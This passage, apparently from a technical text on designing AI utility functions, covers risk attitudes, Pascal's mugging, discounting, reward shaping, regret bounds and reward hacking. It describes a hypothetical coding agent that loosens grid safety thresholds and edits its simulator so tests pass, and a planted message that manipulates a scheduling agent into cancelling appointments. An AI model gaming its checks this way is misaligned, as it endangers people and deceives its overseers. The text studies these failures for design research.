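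All these bounds settle the scale problem by assuming that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same $\beta$. If one rater chooses more consistently than another only because she is more careful, the model therefore assigns her stronger preferences. Tailoring answers to groups also works only where people can receive different things, as coffee drinkers can. It doesn't help when two patients both want a clinic's last appointment.

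## Setting attitudes to risk, extreme outcomes and time

After a designer has combined everyone's welfare into one number, the agent must still compare guaranteed gains with gambles and early gains with late ones. Its attitude to gambles depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, as in the umbrella problem, and the shape of the utility curve determines those distances.

### Curvature and caution

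The clinic's untested scheme has an equal chance of producing a total health gain of 24 or 0, while treating easy cases first produces a gain of 10 for certain. Suppose the agent's utility is the total gain raised to some positive power $a$. The agent prefers a larger gain whatever the value of $a$, so its choices between certain outcomes stay the same, but its attitude to the scheme depends on $a$. The table shows the scheme's certainty equivalent, which is the certain gain that the agent finds as good as the scheme.

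| Power $a$ | Certainty equivalent, $24 \times 0.5^{1/a}$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.0 | Untested scheme |
| 1 | 12.0 | Untested scheme |
| 0.79 | 10.0 | Almost indifferent |
| 0.5 (square root) | 6.0 | Easy cases first |

If utility is the square root of the total gain, going from 0 to 10 adds 3.16 to utility and going from 10 to 24 adds only 1.74, so an agent with 10 will refuse an even bet between ending with 0 and ending with 24. Economists call an agent risk-averse when its utility curve flattens like this. A logarithm also flattens, but it falls to minus infinity at zero. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of the total gain will therefore refuse any option with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of no gain, if another option avoids that chance.

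The designer must also decide which total the curve applies to. Suppose the agent takes the square root of all the health gains since the clinic opened, and past patients gained $b$ units. The agent then compares $\sqrt{b+10}$ with the average of $\sqrt{b+24}$ and $\sqrt{b}$. The two are equal at $b = 8$. When $b$ is larger, the agent switches to the untested scheme, although nothing has changed for the patients it is scheduling.

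The same question arises when many copies of an agent run at once. If 100 clinics face independent versions of this choice, and each agent's utility is the square root of its own clinic's gain, they all refuse the scheme and the combined gain is 1,000. If they all accepted, the combined gain would average 1,200, with only about a 4% chance of falling below 1,000. An agent whose utility was the square root of the combined gain would therefore accept the scheme everywhere, but it would refuse if one hidden flaw would ruin the scheme in every clinic at once.

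Some philosophers think a curved utility function is the wrong way to represent caution. *What is risk aversion?* (Stefansson and Bradley, 2019) describes the complaint that this approach conflates how much someone values an outcome with their attitude to risk. A patient might value every extra healthy year equally and still dislike gambling with those years. Lara Buchak's alternative keeps utility separate from risk attitudes and reduces the probability of doing better than the worst case. If the agent squares that probability, the scheme is worth 0.5² × 24 = 6, even though utility equals health gain.

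Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, find expected utility theory too restrictive, but they point out that Buchak's theory violates Betweenness, the principle that anyone indifferent between two options should value a random choice between them the same as either one. The agent that values the scheme at 6 is indifferent between the scheme and a certain 6. If a coin toss decides which one it gets, it has a 3/4 chance of at least 6 and a 1/4 chance of 24. It values this gamble at (3/4)² × 6 + (1/4)² × 18 = 4.5, so it would give up health to avoid a random choice between two options that it values equally.

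### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays \$2 if that happens on the first toss, \$4 on the second, \$8 on the third, and so on. Heads first appears on toss $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and then pays $2^n$ dollars, so each possible toss adds \$1 to the expected payout, which is infinite. Yet few people would pay even \$50 to play.

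Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, and he took utility to be the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, the expected utility of the game is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n} \ln 2^n = 2\ln 2 = \ln 4,$$

so she finds it exactly as good as \$4.

Bernoulli's answer works for this game, but it fails if the casino pays $e^{2^n}$ dollars instead. The logarithm of that prize is $2^n$, so the expected utility is infinite again. Any utility function without an upper limit has the same problem, because the casino can offer prizes whose utilities double with each toss. If an agent thinks an act has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to such a game, the act has infinite expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser can't rank two such acts.

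### Pascal's mugging

Even finite payoffs can cause problems if they are large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky named one such problem Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. Suppose the reward is $10^{18}$ happy days of life, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in $10^{15}$ that the mugger can deliver it. The expected reward is then 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can compensate by promising a larger reward.

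Someone could do this to the clinic's agent by sending it a message that promises $10^{20}$ units of health if it cancels tomorrow's appointments. If the agent's utility is the total health gain, and it gives the promise the same one in $10^{15}$ chance of being kept, it expects 100,000 units from cancelling and at most 12 from any schedule, so it cancels. The sender can try again the next day.

Bigger promises may be less credible, and the mugger gains nothing by raising a promise if its probability falls faster than its size grows. But AIXI's probabilities do not fall that fast. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and a program needs only about $2\log_2 k$ bits, plus a fixed overhead, to specify a number $k$ and then deliver a payoff of $2^k$. The program's weight therefore shrinks roughly like $1/k^2$, while the payoff doubles each time $k$ rises by one.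 Other programs deliver losses of $2^k$ in response to the same act. For an agent with these beliefs and an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of the act would be a sum of ever larger positive and negative terms, which has no definite value. Standard AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards are bounded.

### The case for and against accepting long shots

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ so large that an $\varepsilon$ chance of $V$, and otherwise nothing, is better than $v$ for certain. Wilkinson argues that refusing all such gambles has worse implications than accepting some of them. An agent that maximises expected total welfare is fanatical in this sense if there is no limit to the possible number of good lives, but Wilkinson's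 arguments rely on weaker premises than that.

Wilkinson begins with a series of small steps. Saving $10^{10}$ lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better again. If a big enough increase in the payoff always makes up for such a small loss of probability, then after about 21 million steps, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough lives is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that an opponent could deny that the trade is always worth making.

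He puts more weight on Scale Independence, his name for the principle that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Bounded utility functions violate it. Suppose saving $x$ lives has a utility of $x/(x+100)$, which never reaches 1. The agent prefers a 90% chance of saving two lives (expected utility 0.018) to saving one for certain (0.010). But it prefers saving 1,000 for certain (0.91) to a 90% chance of saving 2,000 (0.86). Its preference switches to the certain option when that option saves more than 400 lives.

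An agent can respect Scale Independence and still reject fanaticism if it ignores probabilities below a threshold, such as one in a million. However, it would then prefer curing one headache with a probability just above the threshold to saving any number of lives with a probability just below it. Wilkinson finds this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability more absurd than fanaticism.

His other main objection is that the agent's choice can depend on events it cannot affect. The clinic's agent switched to the untested scheme when its total included more than 8 units from past patients. If utility is a curved function of all the welfare there has ever been, the best schedule can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. One family of curves, $-e^{-ax}$ with $a$ above zero, avoids this when the past is known, because adding $b$ to every total multiplies every utility by the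 same positive number. These curves have an upper limit but no lower one, so a tiny chance of a large enough loss can still dominate the decision.

The simplest argument against fanaticism is that its verdicts seem plainly wrong. Wilkinson distrusts this reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* accepts that first intuitions can be biased, but says that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows with reflection.

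The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough to win such gambles. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on decisions by countless agents, so even rare wins will happen eventually. But at the mugger's odds, even a billion agents making a thousand such choices each would have about a 0.1% chance of a single win between them. Wilkinson thinks the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but a designer responsible for one clinic can reasonably care about what happens there.

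*On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) replies to Wilkinson. Scale Independence looks like the easiest premise to resist. Wilkinson defends it by saying that an extra unit of moral value is, by definition, always worth one unit. But someone can agree that every life counts equally and still want to take fewer chances with a thousand lives than with one. That preference is an attitude to risk, and the definition of value does not settle whether it is reasonable.

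In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If this is right, the designer has to choose the agent's attitude. Whichever philosophical view is correct, the designer has a practical reason to choose a moderate attitude, because an agent's probability estimates are least reliable when they are tiny, and anyone who can send it a message can exploit them.

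### What the remedies cost

If utility always lies between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with probability $p$ can contribute at most $p$ to the difference between two acts' expected utilities. The mugger's promise can then change the agent's choice only if the expected utilities of its options are otherwise within $10^{-15}$ of each other.

This protection makes the agent insensitive to large differences when the amounts are already high. With a utility of $x/(x+100)$, the first unit of health adds 0.0099, while going from 10,000 units to 20,000 adds only 0.0049. Replacing the 100 with a larger number makes the insensitivity begin at higher amounts, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to the mugger again. With a constant of $10^{20}$, the promise has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 10^{-15}$ and a schedule that gains 12 units adds only about $10^{-19}$, so the agent cancels the appointments.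 The designer therefore has to choose a constant large enough that the agent still responds to differences at the largest realistic stakes, but small enough that it ignores fantastic promises.

A bound on utility also doesn't stop an agent near the maximum from pursuing small gains in probability. Cohen's agent has bounded rewards, but with almost nothing else left to improve, it never stops spending resources to make its reward safer.

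Ignoring small probabilities goes wrong when they add up across many decisions. Suppose a drug has a one-in-two-million chance of killing each patient. An agent that decides one patient at a time and ignores chances below one in a million never counts this risk, but if it prescribes the drug to ten million people, five of them will die on average.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that agents may ignore very small probabilities. Real decision-makers can't calculate probabilities exactly, he says, so any rule about outcomes with zero probability must allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that a rule for ignoring probabilities below $\varepsilon$ would need a margin too, so agents could ignore those below $2\varepsilon$, then $3\varepsilon$, and eventually all probabilities.

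### Discounting

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step can have 10 units now or 15 in five steps. The later reward is worth $15\gamma^5$ now, so waiting is better when

$$\gamma > (2/3)^{1/5} \approx 0.92.$$

At $\gamma$ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 8.9, so the agent takes the immediate reward of 10. At $\gamma$ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 11.6, so the agent waits.

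The meaning of $\gamma$ depends on the length of a step. With daily steps and $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward a year away keeps 2.6% of its value. If rewards stand for patients' health, the agent will sacrifice 39 units a year from now to gain one today. If engineers switch to hourly steps and forget to change $\gamma$, a reward one day away keeps 79% of its value. To preserve the agent's behaviour, they would have to raise $\gamma$ to about 0.9996.

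One possible justification for discounting is that the process may end before a later reward arrives. If ending is worth nothing, an 8% chance of ending at each step has the same effect as $\gamma$ = 0.92. This justifies only as much discounting as the real risk of ending, and a designer who discounts for that risk shouldn't also include it in the agent's beliefs.

Discounting by the same factor at every step also keeps the agent's plans stable. Suppose a designer instead divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + 0.2t$. An agent offered 10 now or 15 in five steps takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5. If both rewards are ten steps further off, they are worth 3.33 and 3.75, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Ten steps later it takes the 10 instead, though it has learned nothing in the meantime. An agent that foresees this has a reason to restrict its own future choices.

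### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole history does not change the agent's choices. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change them either, provided all histories have the same length. But if the agent can affect how long the process lasts, the constant can change its choices, because it is added more times in longer histories.

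An example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows how this can matter. At each step, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but the risky action has an even chance of ending the process before the payment arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky action is worth

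$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount weight and the other is the chance that the process has survived. The agent plays safe. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the actions pay 0 and 1. The safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, and the agent takes the risk.

For any constant $c$, the safe policy has value $1 + c$ and the risky policy has value $2/3 + c/3$, because the constant applies to only a third of the total discount weight under the risky policy. The agent therefore prefers the safe policy when $c > -1/2$ and the risky one when $c < -1/2$.

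Designers can make this mistake when they penalise an agent for each step to make it hurry. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward per step, gains 10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away, and can end the episode by falling into a pit 2 steps away. Without discounting, reaching the goal gives a return of −10 and falling into the pit gives −2, so the robot heads for the pit.

AIXI has a built-in version of this problem because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability that no further observation arrives as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. The paper proves that the agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, although its specification doesn't explicitly assign that reward.

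Death keeps its value of 0 when a designer shifts the other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value, but if they are all negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

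They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that it would be hard to give the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can also grow overconfident, because it never observes its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that every step carries a 10% risk of death and that no step carries any. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of only 11%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk was. This doesn't apply to actions off that path, so an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff can still believe that jumping would kill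 it.

A designer can stop the constant from affecting the agent's choice by adding an explicit end state and shifting its reward along with the others. In the example with two actions, subtracting 1 from every reward then also gives the agent −1 for each step after the process ends. The safe policy is worth 0 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent chooses the safe policy, as it did originally.

The table shows that the agent chooses differently under the cautious rule described earlier, which has it assume the worst continuation of a history that breaks off.

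| Rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, if ending is worth 0 | Risky policy, if the lowest reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1 and 2) | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| After subtracting 1 (0 and 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the cautious rule, the agent takes the risk both before and after the shift. It assumes that it will keep receiving the lowest reward after the process ends, and the safe action here never gives more than that, so being cautious about rewards does not make the agent cautious about survival.

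### Reward shaping

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add rewards for progress. These can teach the agent unintended behaviour. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to finishing. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

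$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over $n$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the process never ends, $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. If the process ends, this term is zero because the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy.

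Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 5 and back again. It receives an extra reward of 4.5 and then −5. After discounting, these sum to 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the round trip adds no reward. Ng and his colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

The formula also shows when adding a constant to every reward is harmless. In a process that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$. If the process can end, the potential must be zero at the end, so the agent must receive an extra reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$ at the final step. With $c = -1$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, that extra reward is −2, which equals the discounted sum of losing 1 at that step and at every later one. Without it, the agent could avoid the remaining penalties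 by ending the process early.

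## Estimating what an error in the utility function costs

Few changes to a utility function are as harmless as potential-based shaping. A designer who can't rule out a mistake can still estimate the regret it would cause. Regret is the true utility lost when the agent chooses the best act according to the proxy, the function it actually maximises, instead of the truly best act.

### Varying one utility at a time

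Sensitivity analysis takes the least work of any check, and the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends it for finding out how much a utility matters to a decision. The designer varies one utility until the agent's choice changes, then asks whether the true value could lie beyond that point.

In the clinic, an agent that maximises total health gain chooses the untested scheme, which has an even chance of gaining 24 or 0, over treating easy cases first, which gains 10 for certain. If the value of success falls, the agent switches to the easy cases once it drops below 20, because half of 20 is 10. If the value of failure falls instead, the agent switches once it drops below −4, because 24 and −4 average 10. A designer who is confident that success is worth at least 22, but suspects that a failed scheme could leave patients worse off than no treatment, should therefore investigate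 the value of failure. If failure is actually worth −6, the scheme is worth only 9, and choosing it leads to a regret of 1 unit.

Varying one number at a time can miss errors that combine. If success is worth 21 and failure −2, neither number has reached its switching point, but together they make the scheme worth 9.5, so the agent should have turned it down.

Sometimes the analysis shows that a choice depends on whom the designers asked. Health services often count a year of healthy life as 1 and death as 0. Suppose one treatment gives ten years of life without sight and another gives six years with it. The agent should prefer the longer life if a year without sight is worth more than 0.6. Sighted people tend to give such a year a low value, partly because they imagine having to relearn how to deal with the world. If they say 0.5 and blind people say 0.8, the two groups' answers lead to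 different treatments, and the designers can't decide by calculation alone which group's answer to use.

### When every utility is nearly right

Suppose the proxy $\hat U$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility $U$ for every outcome. Expected utilities are averages, so for any act they also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $A$ be the truly best act and $B$ the proxy's best. Then

$$EU(A) \le E\hat U(A) + \varepsilon \le E\hat U(B) + \varepsilon \le EU(B) + 2\varepsilon.$$

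The middle step holds because the proxy rates $B$ at least as highly as $A$, and the other two hold because the error is at most $\varepsilon$. Regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$, and it can be that large. Suppose two acts with certain outcomes are truly worth 10 and 8, and the proxy underrates the first by 1 and overrates the second by 1. Both then score 9, so the agent may pick the worse act, with a regret of 2.

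This limit on regret holds however capable the agent is, because the proxy overrates no outcome by more than $\varepsilon$. The designer must first put the proxy and the true utility function on the same scale, since utilities have no natural unit or zero. Small errors also add up over time. If each step's reward is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the return can be off by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The limit on regret is twice that, or $200\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

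### Average accuracy and Goodhart's law

The $2\varepsilon$ result depends on the largest error over all outcomes, but training and testing control only the average error on a sample. A reward model that is exactly right about 999 outcomes and off by 1 on the thousandth has an average error of only 0.001. An agent that maximises the model's score looks for the highest-scoring outcome, so it tends to pick overrated outcomes more often than random sampling would. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

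Average accuracy does limit regret if the data cover every option. Suppose each option makes up at least a share $q$ of the data and the average error is $e$. No option can then have an error above $e/q$, so regret is at most $2e/q$. But if the rarest option appears once in a million examples, the average error must be at most one two-millionth for this formula to limit regret to 1. The subtitle of a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

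Designers also can't expect to remove the error completely through training. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives three reasons why a trained model falls short of even a perfectly specified objective: there may be no parameter setting that gives exactly the right function, the training data are a finite and often biased sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best fit. Eliminating all three errors would require unlimited model size, data and computing power.

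### A railway junction with one wrong value

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. Two trains are approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches. An unnecessary turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. The agent's utility function is correct for every state except the crash.

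| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Cross and colleagues use a Boltzmann optimiser to represent an agent of limited power. It starts with a probability for each state, multiplies it by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $k$ is the optimising power. At $k = 0$ the probabilities don't change, and as $k$ grows they concentrate on the state with the highest value. The next table applies this rule to the four states when all start out equally likely.

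| Optimising power $k$ | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to people | Expected value to people if the agent had the right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Without limit | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The mistake looks little worse than doing nothing at $k = 1$, but it makes a crash certain once the agent is powerful enough.

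Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude such proxies. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level in the limit, for every kind of optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states some probability. Values run from 0 to 1, and the test guarantees that the agent and people disagree about at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. They prove two results for a finite world with $N$ states:

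- If people don't value all states equally and rate none of them a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when $\beta \ge 1/N$.
- If people rate $m$ states a perfect 1 and use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when $\beta \ge (m+1)/N$.

At the junction, $1/N$ is a quarter. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy must check that the agent is right about all of them. Perfect states make catastrophic proxies easier to rule out, because such a proxy has to underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst state. If 100 states in 1,000 are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101. But a proxy that rates those 100 states and one disaster at 1 isn't catastrophic under this definition, even though an agent that breaks the tie badly will still choose the disaster.

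In a continuous world, for any test of this kind, some catastrophic proxy will pass, however small the allowed errors and however rare larger ones must be. Such a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still assign its highest utility to a tiny region around the worst state.

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that the proxy with the spike isn't a natural one. To estimate the regret from an error, a designer also needs some idea of where errors fall. If training had wrongly given a value of 1 to one of the junction's four states, chosen at random, the regret would be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, for an average of 0.4. The table shows the worst of these four cases.

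### Leaving out something people care about

Designers often know roughly what their utility function omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, with a limit on how much of everything the world can supply at once. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start low and the others high:

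| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system had too little revenue and engagement, but the later losses exceed the early gains. The damage stops at 14.1 only because, in this example, pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources.

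In the general model, lowering any attribute always frees resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also identify when this is certain to push true utility below any given level. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this. The condition fails if giving up one unit of diversity always yields one unit of revenue and people value the two equally, because the agent can then swap one for the other forever without lowering true utility.

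Diminishing returns are common, so that condition is often realistic. The need for a low minimum is more restrictive. If the clinic's utility function omits patients' trust, and trust can't fall below zero, the loss may be serious but has a limit. The theorem also assumes that the agent keeps optimising until it can't increase the proxy any further, and that nobody stops it or changes its objective.

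Neth (2026) raised a different objection. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth found the result insightful but thought it covered too narrow a range of proxies, since a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. This seems fair, because it is at least as easy to imagine a designer who includes every attribute but gets the weights wrong as one who leaves an attribute out.

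Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. An agent with such a proxy at least moves toward the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. They prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind drives expected human value to $\eta$ or below if and only if some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to people. In their restaurant example, the agent's proxy increases with both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet optimising one such proxy sacrifices satisfaction completely.

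The loss from wrong weights depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true utility is $2a + b$ and the agent maximises $a + 2b$. If the limit is $a + b \le 1$, the agent puts everything into $b$ and gets a true utility of 1 out of a possible 2, a loss of 50%. If the limit is $a^2 + b^2 \le 1$, it chooses a mixture with a true utility of 1.79 out of a possible 2.24, a loss of 20%. A designer who knows that the frontier is strongly curved can worry less about the exact weights.

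### Proxies that are always safe to improve

A designer might hope for a proxy that is crude but safe, meaning that raising it never lowers true utility. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no option scores higher than another on that proxy while being truly worth less.

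This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a value of 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 0.9 has a value of 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite Markov decision process, if the agent may use every stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy always differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way, but it may be of little use.

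Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it fails to account for some elaborate plan that would do enormous good, even if an agent optimising the proxy would never find that plan. A designer therefore learns very little from knowing that a reward function is hackable, because nearly all of them are.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a more practical definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The designer chooses a reference policy, such as the system already in use, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for a true value of 1.5. A robot that maximises the proxy for attic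 and bedroom always achieves a true value of at least 2, even if it can randomise, so that proxy is not hackable. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic alone may achieve only 1, which is less than the reference robot achieves.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much designers would have to tell an agent before its objective was safe. They describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designers can forbid this once they have thought of it, but they can't list every such plan in advance.

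The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a proxy that scores only outcomes and that the designer fixed beforehand. If its expected true reward is to reach a safety threshold $V$, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D(V \,\|\, v)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome, averaged over environments. The number $v$ reflects what people would get from an agent that optimised an objective unrelated to their wishes (its mean value plus half a standard deviation). $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with those chances of heads, and it grows as $v$ shrinks.

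Suppose $V$ is 0.5, $v$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $D$ is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for the coding agent because they suppose that specifying one safe course of future observations takes terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these courses because most will be unattainable. In the formula, that corresponds to a $v$ with trillions of zeros after the decimal point. A $v$ that small might be right if nearly all conceivable futures are as worthless as random noise, but the conclusion depends heavily on it.

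A more doubtful assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning how people feel about one blackout reveals nothing about how they feel about another. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The researchers' argument that grouping won't help much also assumes that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. Real instructions such as "keep the hospitals supplied" cover a vast number of futures, and people who dislike one disaster usually dislike similar ones. The main question the theorem leaves open is how far an agent can generalise from such instructions.

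In this model, the agent is dangerous because it is competent; an agent that acts at random can't carry out a plan as elaborate as rewriting the simulator. The result doesn't apply if designers limit the agent's optimisation or keep updating its objective.

### Suboptimal or catastrophic?

A designer can't decide from regret alone whether to deploy an agent. If the agent achieves 90 when 100 was possible, its regret is 10, whether people would have got 50 or 95 without it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other points of comparison. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple random course of events unrelated to their wishes, as if the benefits of past human effort had vanished. The severity of a failure is how far the outcome falls from the baseline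 value towards the orthogonal value.

In their grid-world example these values are about 7.8 and 0. An agent that achieves 7 takes away only a tenth of what people had, while one that achieves 0.78 takes away nine tenths. They argue that the worst possible outcome would be a poor lower reference point, because the usual worry is an agent that is indifferent to people, not one that aims to hurt them. They previously used the result of optimising an unrelated objective, but gave that up because it depends on what an agent with that objective would manage to do.

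### Measured overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) directly measured how much is lost by optimising a learned proxy. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

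They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the initial one, a measure of how far its answers have drifted. Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{and}\quad d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. Best-of-$n$ sampling means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one that the proxy rates highest. Its curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it up to $n$ = 60,000.

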